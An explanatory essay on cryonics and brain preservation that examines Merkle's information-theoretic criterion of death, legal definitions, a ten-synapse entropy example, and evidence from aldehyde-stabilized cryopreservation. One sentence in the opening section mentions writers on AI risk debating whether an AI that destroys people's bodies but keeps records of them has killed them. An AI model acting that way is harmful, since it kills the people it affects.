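# Information-theoretic death and the status of people stored but never run

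## What it means for a person to be stored and never run

Brain preservation is the attempt to keep the structure of a person's brain intact after the heart has stopped, so that later technology might restore the person. Its best-known form is cryonics, which relies on extreme cold. Defenders of brain preservation tend to hold that a person has not fully died while her brain still contains the information behind her memories and character, and they call the loss of that information "information-theoretic death". This leaves unclear the status of a person whose brain is stored in good condition but who is never restored.

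Suppose that Ruth, who is seventy, has a cancer that no treatment can check. Her heart stops, a doctor pronounces her dead, and a waiting team preserves her brain so well that every connection between its cells stays where it was. Nothing in the brain is active, and Ruth thinks and feels nothing. The brain remains in this condition for centuries and nobody ever revives her. (Real storage has been less dependable. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, recall that the first cryonics organisations were so badly run that bodies thawed and decomposed.)

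None of the words "dead", "alive" and "suspended" fits Ruth easily. Her bank and her children would probably say she died on the day her heart stopped. But if a surgeon could have woken her a hundred years later, and she would have known her children's names, "dead" seems premature. *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death*, by the philosophers Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes on the Blog of the APA, describes the problem: if death is irreversible by definition, anyone who can come back was never dead. "Alive" is also an awkward word for an organ in which nothing has happened for a century. "Suspended" seems the natural compromise, but people mostly use it for things that will resume, which Ruth never does.

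Cryonics has raised this question since the 1960s. The earliest entry in Cryonics Archive's *Complete List of Non-Confidential Cryopreserved Alcor Patients* is James Bedford, preserved on 12 January 1967. A recent count in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Gelecekte uyanma umuduyla insanları dondurdular* gives 566 people in storage in the United States and 109 in Russia. All cryopreserved people are legally dead today, and nobody has revived one. Alcor, the Arizona organisation that holds Bedford, acknowledges this in a statement in IFLScience's *Almost 200 People Are Cryopreserved In Arizona Waiting To Be Resurrected*. Doctors face a similar question with patients who show no signs of life but might still be resuscitated. Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?* describes Anna Bågenholm, a radiologist who was trapped in a frozen Norwegian stream for over an hour in 1999, showed no signs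 of life when rescuers reached her, and made a near-full recovery. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether an AI that destroys people's bodies but keeps records of them has killed them.

### What there is to store

Neurons are brain cells that send electrical signals along branching fibres. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the signal usually crosses as a release of chemicals. The connectome is the complete map of these connections. McKenzie and colleagues argue that long-term memory depends on it. People can recall an old memory in under a second, recall draws on brain regions millimetres to centimetres apart, and electrical signalling through the connectome is the only known process fast enough to link those regions. The wiring alone is probably not enough, because proteins such as ion channels and receptors affect what a signal does when it arrives. McKenzie and colleagues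 therefore conclude that the connectome and its molecules should be preserved together. This is a best estimate, and neuroscientists still disagree about which molecules long-term memory needs.

When blood stops reaching the brain, activity fails well before structure does. *What Is Death?*, an extract from the book *The Future Loves You*, follows a woman through an untreated cardiac arrest at home. She loses consciousness after about fifteen seconds. By about ninety seconds, her neurons have run out of the energy to send signals along their fibres. Somewhere between five and twenty minutes, present medicine can no longer restore her to consciousness. Yet her synapses remain identifiable under a microscope for at least four hours, and often for most of a day. A visible synapse may already have lost molecules that mattered, so her memories may not last as long. Still, because the synapses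 persist for hours, a preservation team thinks it worth starting after the heart has stopped.

### Three forms of storage

Ruth's brain could be vitrified, chemically fixed or scanned into a file. Each method leaves a stored record, meaning something that holds information about her while no mental process is going on. Running her would mean restarting her mental processes, and what that would require differs a good deal between these forms.

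To vitrify a brain, technicians replace much of its water with cryoprotectants, which work like antifreeze, and cool it until it becomes a glass-like solid without ice crystals. Liquid nitrogen at −196 °C can then keep it almost unchanged. Running Ruth from this state would mean repairing the original tissue, warming it, and giving it a body or a substitute for one. Proposals for doing this rely on molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical devices that could repair tissue molecule by molecule. Wilkins reports in *Wake Up Buddy* that the brain of the gerontologist L. Stephen Coles, legally dead since 2014, spent over ten years at −146 °C before his friend Greg Fahy, a cryobiologist, took samples and judged it astonishingly well preserved. Fahy was assessing a friend's tissue, and his finding does not bring Coles closer to revival.

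Chemical fixation uses aldehydes such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, which bind proteins to one another and lock the tissue in place. The fixed brain can be kept in preservative fluid above freezing, or soaked in cryoprotectant and stored below freezing. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, tracked the soaking with CT scans in three human brains and found that it took about nine months. When vitrification follows fixation, the combined method is called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC). Fixation preserves shapes very well but alters the chemistry, and by any ordinary test of viability the cells are dead. To run Ruth in her own tissue, a machine would have to distinguish each artificial bond from the natural ones and cut it, which nobody can do or expects to do soon. The alternative is to scan the fixed brain and run the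 scan.

A digital scan begins with fixation too. Researchers cut the brain into slices, often tens of nanometres thick, and image them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The procedure destroys the brain and leaves a file. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes complete connectomes of a roundworm and of adult fruit flies. The data for even a small mammal's brain can run to exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), and a scanned human being is still hypothetical.

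Running a scan would mean building an emulation, a program that reproduces how that particular brain works. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from simulation, which matches what a system does without reproducing the causes inside it. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely produce an invented answer. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. By this standard, a chatbot that talks like Ruth is not Ruth running, even if it convinces her friends. The standard is hard to meet because a wiring diagram leaves out much about how its neurons behave, and researchers cannot yet infer that behaviour from structure alone.

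### What death is, and how to tell

Two neurologists could agree on the position of every synapse in Ruth's brain and still disagree about whether she is dead, because they started from different definitions of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* distinguishes what death is from how anyone can know that it has happened. A definition states what death is, which might be the irreversible end of an organism's integrated functioning or the irreversible loss of personhood. A criterion is a general physiological standard for deciding that death has occurred, such as the irreversible loss of all brain function. Doctors then need tests that show whether a patient meets the criterion.

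Much of that disagreement is about whether death happens to the organism or to the person. A human organism is a living body that breathes, digests and maintains itself. A person, as meant here, is a subject with memories, a character and a point of view. The two normally end together, but intensive care has made it possible for them to end at different times. Doctors declared Jahi McMath dead in 2013 under California law because her brain had ceased to function, and declared her dead again in 2018 under New Jersey law when her circulation and breathing had stopped. There is a serious case that only the later date was right if death is the end of the organism, but if it is the end of the person, she may have died years earlier.

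For Ruth the same choice matters even more. Her organism has stopped functioning and most of her body is gone. Someone who thinks of her as an organism therefore has good reason to say that she is dead, most clearly if she is stored as a file, which has no metabolism that could restart. Someone who thinks of her as a person will want to know whether her memories and character can still be recovered. McKenzie and colleagues take the psychological view to be the predominant one among philosophers and the general public. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* notes that usually only cryonics enthusiasts defend the information-theoretic idea of death, although it overlaps with theories of personal identity that philosophers have defended for centuries. The overlap is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it does not show that a person can persist through a period in which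 she has no psychology, only the structures that once produced it.

### The legal standard in the United States

Lawmakers had to settle on a definition of death sooner than philosophers did. From the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after her brain had failed, so the old test of pulse and breath no longer gave a clear answer. According to Bioethics Today's *By Statute or by Common Law?*, the legal standard in nearly all states comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980). Under the Act, a person is dead if they have sustained either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions ...". Doctors must make the determination "in accordance with accepted medical standards". Maine, for example, enacted this wording unchanged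 in 1983.

In the vocabulary above, the Act supplies two criteria. The commissioners left the tests to the medical profession and did not say what death fundamentally is. Because they wrote "entire brain", patients in a persistent vegetative state, who have lost awareness but still breathe, do not count as dead. An American court therefore cannot treat the end of the person as sufficient for death while the brain stem works.

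They also did not explain "irreversible", and Ruth's status depends heavily on what that word means. A cardiac arrest may be reversible in a hospital with a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body and irreversible in a hospital without one. Ruth's stopped heart is as irreversible as any by present means, but it may be reversible by some means that physics allows. A stop that could be reversed but never will be is a third case.

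In practice the law treats her as dead, and cryonics depends on this. A team that started work before a doctor pronounced her dead could be charged with murder, as Buben and Stokes point out. *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* (Best, 2008) describes how, after the pronouncement, the team first mechanically restores circulation and respiration, the functions whose loss has just made the patient legally dead. Whetstine, Streat, Darwin and Crippen reported in 2005 that some patients then show pupil reactions and spontaneous movement, and they asked whether these patients were alive again or had never really been dead.

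### Legal, clinical and information-theoretic death

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and long-standing advocate of cryonics, distinguishes three senses of "death" in cases like these. A person is legally dead when declared dead under local law, and clinically dead when heartbeat and breathing stop. *Information-Theoretic Death* adds a criterion that Merkle first published in 1992, under which a person is dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them, even in principle.

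His examples show that a person can be dead in one sense but not in another. A court may declare a sailor legally dead while he is alive on a desert island. A patient with a do-not-resuscitate order, which instructs staff not to try to restart her heart, can be clinically and legally dead when they could still have revived her. Someone who has a heart attack and is then cremated is dead in every sense, because burning destroys the structures too. Conversely, a patient whose brain has decayed while a ventilator kept her body going could be dead by Merkle's criterion before any doctor had signed a death certificate.

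Merkle claims that death is a change in someone's standing within the group, not in the patient. This is plainly right for the sailor. But it is an odd claim about the person who was cremated, and it fits badly with Merkle's own criterion, which depends on the physical state of a brain and not on anyone's opinion of it.

He also considers a patient much like Ruth, preserved by ASC, and concludes that the patient would be legally and clinically dead beyond dispute but probably not dead in the information-theoretic sense. Ruth would definitely not be dead in that sense, because the case stipulates that her brain is intact. By Merkle's test, she would not be dead on the first day of storage or three hundred years later, since the same structures would still be in place, whether or not anyone ever intended to wake her.

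## The information-theoretic criterion of death

That verdict on Ruth depends on how Merkle words his test, and he has changed the wording more than once. He first published it in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), a paper on whether any technology consistent with known chemistry and physics could repair frozen tissue. In a longer version, Merkle (1994) complains that the criteria doctors use for death change with the treatments they happen to have. Chest compressions are one example. According to *Defining Death*, an essay on brain preservation, 70 per cent of the twenty patients in a landmark study of 1960 survived cardiac arrest, partly thanks to compressions, and over the next few decades doctors came to treat a stopped heart as a reason to begin treatment. Merkle wanted a criterion that no new treatment could overturn. He acknowledges in his notes that similar definitions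 were already well known in the cryonics literature.

Under Merkle's 1992 wording, a person is dead once "their memories, personality, hopes, dreams, etc. have been destroyed in the information-theoretic sense". He then applies the test already described to "the structures in the brain" and adds the converse. If these structures are "sufficiently intact" that someone could in principle infer the state of the person's memory and personality, then someone could also in principle restore the person to working order, and the person is not dead.

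His later statement, in *Information-Theoretic Death*, omits the opening sentence, including its mention of hopes and dreams. More importantly, it no longer requires the structures to be "in the brain", which leaves room for an artificial brain, or to be "sufficiently intact". It requires only that somebody could in principle infer the state of the person's memory and personality, and it doesn't limit where the evidence comes from. Taken literally, this might mean that a person survives if these could be inferred from her letters.

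### The argument

Merkle's favourite illustration is a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window onto concrete. It stops working at once, but the magnetic pattern on its disk is still there, and with enough effort a technician could recover everything. Merkle thinks someone whose heart has just stopped is in a similar condition. Cremation leaves no such pattern, and he points out that people destroy classified documents in the same way, by burning them and stirring the ashes.

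He does not set out his argument in numbered steps, but it has four premises:

1. A person survives as long as her memory and personality survive.
2. Physical structures in the brain encode memory and personality.
3. If damage to these structures leaves distinguishable traces, someone could in principle work out from the traces what the structures were like.
4. What someone can work out in this way, someone could in principle restore.

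He concludes that a person dies only when the information about those structures is gone.

The argument has a gap just before its conclusion, because the fact that someone could restore Ruth's memory does not show that the memory exists in the meantime. If builders demolish a house and keep the plans, they can rebuild it, but nobody would say that it is still standing. Merkle's answer has to be that memory is more like the data on the disk than like the house. This is plausible for memory, since Ruth still had the memory of her wedding when she was not thinking about it, and at those times it was only a structure in her brain. It is less obvious that Ruth herself could exist as only a structure.

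The second premise has good support, at least for long-term memory. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until her brain shows no electrical activity for up to an hour. *Defining Death* cites evidence that many such patients, including musicians and artists, recover with little change in their long-term memory, so these memories do not need continuous activity to last. *Information-Theoretic Death* adds an argument from physics. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain, so a finite number of bits would describe a brain completely. Merkle infers that a digital description could capture a mind in full, much as an MP3 file captures a piece of music. But the bound applies equally to Ruth's kidneys, and it does not show which part of the brain's description matters for memory, or whether a description of a mind can be that mind.

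For the fourth premise, Merkle relies on molecular nanotechnology. He estimates that about 3 × 10¹⁵ hypothetical molecular devices, weighing at most about 53 grams in total, could deal with every molecule in a brain in roughly three years. In *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Merkle (1994) recalls a 1993 nanotechnology conference where more than half of about 150 researchers expected the technology within 20 to 40 years. Most of that period has now passed. This is a reason to distrust the forecast, but it does little to weaken the premise, which requires only that the laws of nature permit such a repair.

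### A brain with ten synapses

A small example, which is not Merkle's, makes the third premise easier to assess. Suppose that Ruth's brain has only ten synapses, that each is either weak or strong, and that their strengths determine her entire memory and character. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, each a different possible person. An investigator who knows nothing about Ruth regards them all as equally likely and needs the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, or ten bits of information, to find out which one Ruth was.

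Suppose a chemical reaction during storage turns every weak synapse into a blue speck and every strong one into a red speck. No synapse remains, and the tissue could never work again. But no information is lost, because each of the 1,024 persons would have left a different pattern of specks. An investigator who understands the reaction can tell from the specks exactly who Ruth was.

Suppose instead that an acid destroys three synapses and leaves nothing in their place. The investigator can see seven settings and has to guess the other three, which leaves 2³ = 8 candidates. Three bits are lost, and no future technology can determine from these remains which of the eight was Ruth.

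Finally, suppose a surge of current sets all ten synapses to strong. Ruth's brain looks perfectly healthy and might work. But every one of the 1,024 persons would have ended up in this state, so the investigator learns nothing by examining it. All ten bits are lost, even though this brain looks far healthier than the least recognisable remains, which preserved all ten.

Information theorists measure this kind of loss by conditional entropy. Let X be the original state of the brain and Y the remains. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average number of bits that someone who has examined Y would still need in order to identify X:

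H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

The sum runs over every pair of an original state x and a remnant y. Here p(x, y) is the probability that both occur, and p(x|y) is the probability that x was the original, given that y remains. If the remains always leave N equally likely candidates, the formula reduces to log₂ N, which gives 0, 3 and 10 bits for the three kinds of damage. Complete recovery is possible in principle when H(X|Y) is zero, but the remains give no information about the original when H(X|Y) equals the investigator's original uncertainty, here ten bits.

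Real synapses are not independent of one another, so the surviving ones can help identify the state of the lost ones. If Ruth's tenth synapse had always matched her first, there would have been only 512 possible persons, and losing the last three synapses would leave four candidates instead of eight. A change in a single real synapse also leaves many traces. Song, in *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive*, estimates that a human brain has about 250 trillion synapses, and calculates that a synapse that grows by half a femtolitre (a femtolitre is a millionth of a billionth of a litre) gains roughly 500,000 protein molecules. Damage would have to obscure a large share of those molecules before the change became unreadable.

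### Codebreaking and damaged tissue

Merkle, who has also worked on cryptography, compares a damaged brain to a message in cipher. The healthy brain is the original message, freezing and lack of oxygen are the encryption, and whoever repairs the brain has to break the code. His model is the attack on rotor machines, such as the German Enigma. A rotor is a disc with 26 electrical contacts on each face, whose wiring swaps each letter for another. Several rotors sit side by side and turn as the operator types, so the overall swap keeps changing. Three rotors with unknown wiring allow about 10⁸⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one.

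Merkle explains that the codebreaker gets round this by working with probabilities. She first treats every possible connection in every rotor as equally likely and deciphers the message, which produces text in which all letters are equally common. Real English is uneven, with many more e's than b's. She therefore makes one connection slightly more probable and deciphers the message again. If the letter frequencies become more uneven, she is closer to the true wiring and keeps the change. She can find the wiring by repeating this many times. The procedure is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the hidden arrangement that best accounts for the evidence. According to Merkle, it broke three-rotor machines on a rather small computer in the late 1970s.

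He proposes to treat brain tissue in the same way. Suppose bad storage has left it unclear which of two cells a nerve fibre led to. The repairers give each possibility a probability, simulate the visual system, show the simulated retina some images and check whether the visual cortex responds as it should. If it does not, they adjust the wiring a little and try again.

This works well for whatever brains have in common. Nearly everyone's visual cortex responds similarly to a moving line, so a simulation will expose a wrong guess. But if Ruth's first dog was black, a brain that remembered a brown dog would work equally well, and no simulation could expose the error. Merkle says that his method would reach a structure "consistent with the original data", but for memories unique to Ruth, many structures might be. In the ten-synapse brain with three synapses missing, maximum likelihood estimation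 can only pick one of the eight candidates, and it will be wrong seven times out of eight.

Merkle warns that people have often wrongly called a cipher unbreakable, as German scientists did with Enigma. This is a fair warning against declaring preserved brains hopeless, but one cipher, the one-time pad, really is unbreakable. It mixes the message with a random key of the same length, used only once, so every possible message is equally compatible with the result. Merkle compares the random heat that enters the tissue from outside to an unknown key. If enough of this noise reached the structures that hold a memory, the memory would be unrecoverable for the same reason. Experiments must determine whether freezing or fixation adds that much noise.

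### Does anyone ever die?

Merkle remarks that the laws of physics are reversible, so complete information about a body's original state should in principle be recoverable after freezing. The same argument seems to apply to cremation. On the usual view in physics, the exact state of the ash, smoke, heat and light after a cremation determines the exact state of the body before it. If so, nobody who has been cremated would be dead by Merkle's criterion, although cremation is his own standard example of death.

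Merkle partly answers this by noting that reversibility strictly holds only in a closed system, which a crematorium is not. Some of the fire's light escapes into space, where nobody can overtake it, and the warm gas mixes with the atmosphere, where its molecules collide with many others. H(X|Y) is zero if Y includes everything the fire affected, and enormous if Y is an urn of ashes. The sensible reading of "in principle" is therefore that an investigator with any technology the laws of nature permit could collect the necessary evidence and work backwards from it.

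This reading preserves the cremation example but makes the criterion imprecise, because it is unclear how much of a dispersing cloud an ideal investigator could gather. The imprecision does little harm, since the uncertain cases lie somewhere between a vitrified brain and an urn of ashes, which are very different. The reading also makes some common statements of the idea look careless. *Defining Death* compares legal death to a book whose pages lie scattered around a building and information-theoretic death to a book burnt to dust, and adds that the second loss is irreversible on our present understanding of physics. It would be more accurate to say that the text still exists in a form that nobody could ever collect.

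In *Information-Theoretic Death*, Merkle concedes that information-theoretic death could be reversed if certain kinds of time travel proved feasible. But by his own definition, anyone a time traveller could recover was never dead. He should have conceded instead that people might be wrong about who is dead, because they might be wrong about physics.

### Partial loss

Most real cases lie between an intact brain and ashes, and Merkle offers no figure for how much loss amounts to death. He admits that it is unclear exactly when a brain without blood flow reaches that point. He would accept the loss of short-term memory, which he expects preservation to destroy. But he thinks preservation would have been useless for one patient in whom a fluid-filled cavity had replaced about four-fifths of the brain tissue.

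A number of bits would make a poor threshold, because it does not reliably show how much of a person is left. Suppose that storage erases none of the ten synapses but reverses each one with a probability of 11 per cent, so that a synapse that looks strong may once have been weak. This loses about half a bit per synapse, or five bits in all, compared with three bits when the acid destroyed three synapses. Yet an investigator who trusts what she sees will get 8.9 of the ten settings right on average, compared with 8.5 after the acid, when she sees seven and guesses the other three. The brain that lost more information can therefore be reconstructed more accurately. Neither measure reflects whether the affected synapses stored a daughter's name or the layout of a railway station.

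Other definitions do not settle the matter either. Doyle's "absolutely irreversible death" (2018), which *Defining Death* treats as another name for the same idea, requires the loss of all information that the brain may ever have held. By that definition, a person has not died if someone could recover the memory of a single childhood smell from her brain. If survival instead required every detail to remain, ordinary forgetting would count as death. *Defining Death* proposes that a person dies when she loses the information that she values. This explains why a small stroke is not death, but it makes a person's status depend on her tastes. Of two patients with identical brain damage, one might be dead and the other alive because only the first had cared so much about music. It is also unclear how the definition applies to a depressed patient who values nothing in her own mind.

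The best reply is that survival comes in degrees. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* quotes Robert Ettinger, the founder of the cryonics movement, who thought that people have "degrees of identity" which others can measure by whatever standard suits their purpose. On this view, Ruth has mostly survived if she has lost a tenth of her memories, and mostly has not if she has lost nine-tenths. There is no exact point at which she dies, just as there is none at which a man goes bald. Courts and doctors still need a line, and they would have to draw it for practical reasons.

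In 1988 doctors found a brain tumour in Thomas Donaldson, who was 46, and expected it to kill him by 1993. Because the tumour would gradually destroy his brain, he asked the Californian courts to let doctors hasten his death so that a team could preserve the brain first. The courts refused. As *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* argues, anyone who accepts the information-theoretic criterion should conclude that Donaldson was not asking for euthanasia, because the tumour threatened to kill him and preservation might have saved him. But he lived until 2006, so if he had won, he would have given up many years of ordinary life for a revival that nobody could promise.

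### Diaries and relatives

Merkle's shorter wording leaves it unclear whether evidence from outside the brain counts. Suppose Ruth has lost three of her ten synapses, and her daughter remembers something that settles one of them, leaving four candidates instead of eight. A box of old letters might settle the other two. If all this counts towards Y, Ruth's daughter could kill her by burning the letters, which is hard to believe.

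Letters and relatives would rarely be enough without a brain, because countless different brains could have produced the same letters. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* discusses Augustine's *Confessions*, which is full of autobiography and still in print, although nobody thinks Augustine has survived in it. The paper argues that this does not threaten the criterion, because the book is far from a complete record of the man and could not pass Turing's test, which requires a machine to hold a conversation like an intelligent being. The first reason is good, but the second would apply equally to Ruth's brain in storage, which cannot hold a conversation either.

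Even a complete record might not be enough. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man called Charles whose apparent memories match everything historians can check about Guy Fawkes's life, and explain things about Fawkes that had puzzled them. Williams denied that Charles is Fawkes. A defender of Merkle can agree by returning to the 1992 wording, which requires structures in the brain to be sufficiently intact. On this reading, letters may help a repairer interpret damaged tissue but cannot replace it. A daughter who burns her mother's letters makes her mother's brain harder to repair, but does not kill her unless the brain was already almost too damaged to repair.

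### Can anyone apply the test?

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung objects in his book *Connectome* (2012) that Merkle's definition matters more to philosophers than to anyone assessing a patient, because applying it would require knowing exactly how the brain stores memory and personality. Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release* describes Seung's chapter on brain preservation, "To Freeze or to Pickle", as an earnest analysis with discouraging conclusions.

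The ten-synapse example stipulated what X was, but nobody knows what X is for a real brain. A pathologist can therefore describe the remains in great detail and still be unable to calculate how much they reveal about X. McKenzie and colleagues, who favour brain preservation, accept that doubts will remain until someone can reliably decode memories from static brains. *What are memories made of* asked neuroscientists for the probability that someone could in theory extract memories from a brain preserved by ASC, and a probability is appropriate while the question is unsettled.

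A criterion can be correct before anyone knows how to apply it. But Merkle also uses the criterion to recommend preservation to people who are dying now, and its correctness alone does not support that recommendation.

A better reply to Seung's objection starts with brains that are either perfectly preserved or completely destroyed. Mike Darwin, a veteran of cryonics, argues in *Does Personal Identity Survive Cryopreservation* that only a limited number of structures and chemicals in the brain could plausibly encode memory and personality. If all of them have gone, the person has gone too, whichever of them held the memories and personality. Conversely, if the brain's entire molecular structure can be inferred from the remains, so can whatever part of it holds memory. Mathematically, H(f(X)|Y) is never greater than H(X|Y), where f(X) is any feature that depends only on X. So a neuroscientist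 who knows almost nothing about memory could still tell whether the person had survived in a perfectly preserved brain or a cremated one. Seung's objection still applies fully to the brains in between, in which some of the candidates have survived and others have not.

Song, who works on preserving people at the end of life, argues that preservation has never had to wait for full understanding. Kurt Benirschke started the San Diego Frozen Zoo in 1975 to store cells from endangered animals. Biologists knew by then that DNA carries heredity and that cells can survive freezing, but nobody had cloned a mammal. Fifty years later, the samples are coming into use. The comparison is encouraging, but it leaves out that a thawed cell reads its own DNA, so Benirschke could test his method by checking that the cells still lived, without understanding the code. Someone will have to read the synapses of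 a brain in fixative from outside, which requires knowing how synapses store information.

### Are people organisms?

Philosophers who identify a person with her organism reject the first premise. They regard well-preserved memories as merely part of what a dead animal leaves behind. Merkle argues that people do not really believe this. He says doctors hesitate to call a patient in a persistent vegetative state dead because they hope her memories are still there, and that they would declare her dead if they knew the structures storing them were gone. This is doubtful, since American law counts such a patient as alive however hopeless her case, and many relatives would agree.

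A thought experiment by Sydney Shoemaker gives Merkle more support. Surgeons remove the brains of two men, Brown and Robinson, and an assistant puts Brown's brain into Robinson's head by mistake. The man who wakes up recognises Brown's wife, remembers Brown's life and knows nothing of Robinson's. Shoemaker concluded that he is Brown, and most people find this conclusion hard to reject. Someone who identifies persons with organisms has to say that he is Robinson and is massively deluded.

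But Brown's brain was alive when it was moved to another head. The case suggests that a person goes where her working brain goes, which is compatible with the view that she ends when the brain stops working. To show that memories alone are enough, *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* cites John Locke's story of a prince whose consciousness enters a cobbler's body. In Locke's version, however, the prince's soul carries his consciousness into the new body. In Merkle's account, only information carries it over, and information, unlike a soul, is easy to copy.

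Merkle's best option is to grant that Ruth's organism is dead and insist that people who dread death mostly dread the end of their minds. The criterion would then mark the point after which no means permitted by the laws of nature could reverse that loss. The paper on double effect similarly gives up on strict identity and, following Derek Parfit, asks only whether there will be someone psychologically continuous with the patient. This is a strong position, although a biologist could fairly reply that it changes the subject from death to what people care about.

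### A record that nobody runs

Under the information-theoretic criterion, Ruth's status in storage depends only on the condition of her record. *The Third State* compares a preserved person to a computer that is switched off but has kept all its data, which nobody would call destroyed. The computer keeps its data even if nobody ever turns it on, so Ruth does not die if the last firm that could have revived her goes bankrupt. She dies when a fire, a thaw or a careless deletion leaves too little for anyone to infer who she was. Merkle compares a premature thaw to a train hitting an ambulance and killing the patient on the way to hospital.

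This does not mean that she is alive until then. Merkle defines when a person is dead and when she is not dead, but does not say what else being alive requires. *Defining Death* holds that human life requires certain patterns of electrochemical activity in the brain, and Ruth has had none since the day her heart stopped. Together, the two definitions imply that she spends centuries neither alive nor dead, and that if her storage vessel fails, she dies then, without having had a thought in storage.

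## What brain preservation keeps and what it loses

The example of Ruth assumes that her brain is in perfect condition. In practice, how well a brain is preserved depends heavily on the method and on how soon a team can start. Researchers have preserved whole rabbit and pig brains so well that they could trace the connections between neurons in samples under an electron microscope, but nobody has published comparable evidence for a whole human brain. It is therefore uncertain whether the people now in storage are dead by Merkle's criterion, and the answer probably differs between them.

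### Ice and shrinkage

Ice is the oldest problem in cryonics. When unprotected tissue freezes, ice crystals tear the cell membranes and the contents leak out. McKenzie and colleagues add that proteins can change shape as they lose the water around them. Enough cryoprotectant prevents this, because the solution thickens as it cools and sets as a glass (vitrifies) before crystals can form. Fahy and Wowk (2015), in *Principles of Cryopreservation by Vitrification*, note that vitrification also removes the need to find a cooling rate that suits every type of cell, which helps in an organ with as many cell types as the brain.

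Cryoprotectant is difficult to get into the brain. Technicians pump it through the blood vessels, a process called perfusion, but the tight lining of the brain's vessels (the blood-brain barrier) lets water out more readily than it lets cryoprotectant in, so the brain dries out. 21st Century Medicine, a Californian cryobiology company, cooled whole brains to −130 °C without ice forming, but according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, the brains shrank to half their original size. This squeezed the nerve fibres together so tightly that tracing them became virtually impossible.

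Shrinkage preserves information as long as brains that differed beforehand can still be told apart afterward. An abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation offers some evidence that the damage is of this milder kind. The researchers perfused a whole human brain with M22, a cryoprotectant mixture, and then took small samples of the cortex. No ice formed in the samples during cooling or warming. Under the microscope, the cells looked dark and dehydrated, but they and their synapses were mostly intact. When the researchers partly diluted the mixture, the large pyramidal cells regained their normal shape.

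This is encouraging, but a few cells that regain their shape are much weaker evidence than a traced network. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's 2016 *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the foundation, wrote that the procedure cryonics organisations had been selling for years had failed to meet even his minimal standards of evidence that it preserved the brain's circuitry.

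### Fixing the brain first

ASC avoids the shrinkage by first perfusing the brain with glutaraldehyde, which anchors proteins to the cell's internal skeleton and stops enzymes from working. Almost all decay ends within minutes, and after about an hour the brain is stable enough to sit at room temperature for days. McIntyre and Fahy tested the method on rabbits and pigs in *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2015).

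McIntyre and Fahy then added ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of many car antifreezes, and raised its concentration over several hours to 65 grams per 100 millilitres of solution. Because fixation had already stopped the brain from decaying, they could do this slowly and at a comfortable temperature, and the brain did not visibly shrink. Finally, they cooled it to −135 °C, at which point it was a solid glass.

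The researchers rewarmed the brains, washed out the ethylene glycol and examined samples from many regions with an electron microscope. In both species, the fibres were easy to trace and the synapses were clearly defined. The Brain Preservation Foundation judged the images almost identical to those of brains that had only been fixed, and attributed some minor artefacts to fixation itself.

Hayworth had set up a prize for a method that could keep a brain's fine structure for at least a century. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the two main requirements were that a judge could follow each fibre unambiguously from one microscope image to the next, and that membranes and other cell parts looked the way neuroscientists expect. Prisco (2016), in *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won*, names the judges as Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, the neuroscientist who had doubted that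 anyone could apply Merkle's definition. The rabbit brain won in 2016, and Popular Science's *Researchers Have Preserved An Entire Rabbit Brain* puts the award at $26,735. The pig brain won the Large Mammal Prize on 13 March 2018, according to Wiley (2018) in *Implications of the BPF large mammal brain preservation prize*.

The prizes are good evidence that ASC preserves wiring, with some reservations. The Brain Preservation Foundation had helped pay for the experiments it later judged. Its *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that Hayworth watched the rabbit brain go into cold storage and come out the next day, so the claim about a century of storage rests on chemistry almost stopping at −135 °C, not on a long trial. The judges also saw only samples, which cannot establish Hayworth's claim in the Foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation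 procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* that "every neuron and synapse looks beautifully preserved across the entire brain".

A good picture is also an imperfect measure of information. McKenzie and colleagues point out that it can be too strict a test. The vesicles that store a neuron's signalling chemicals may fall apart after death, but their molecules stay nearby for a while, and a future investigator might infer from them where the vesicles had been. The test can also be too lenient, because a sharp membrane does not show that the right receptors are still in it. Neuroscientists expect glutaraldehyde to keep most proteins, fats and nucleic acids roughly where they were. But electrical activity certainly ends and the differences in electric charge across cell membranes disappear, so whatever Ruth was thinking in her last few seconds is probably lost.

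### Delay after death

The researchers anaesthetised the rabbits and pigs and began perfusion while the animals' hearts were still beating, an advantage no cryonics patient has had. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, know of no jurisdiction where a team may begin the procedure on a person before a professional has pronounced her dead.

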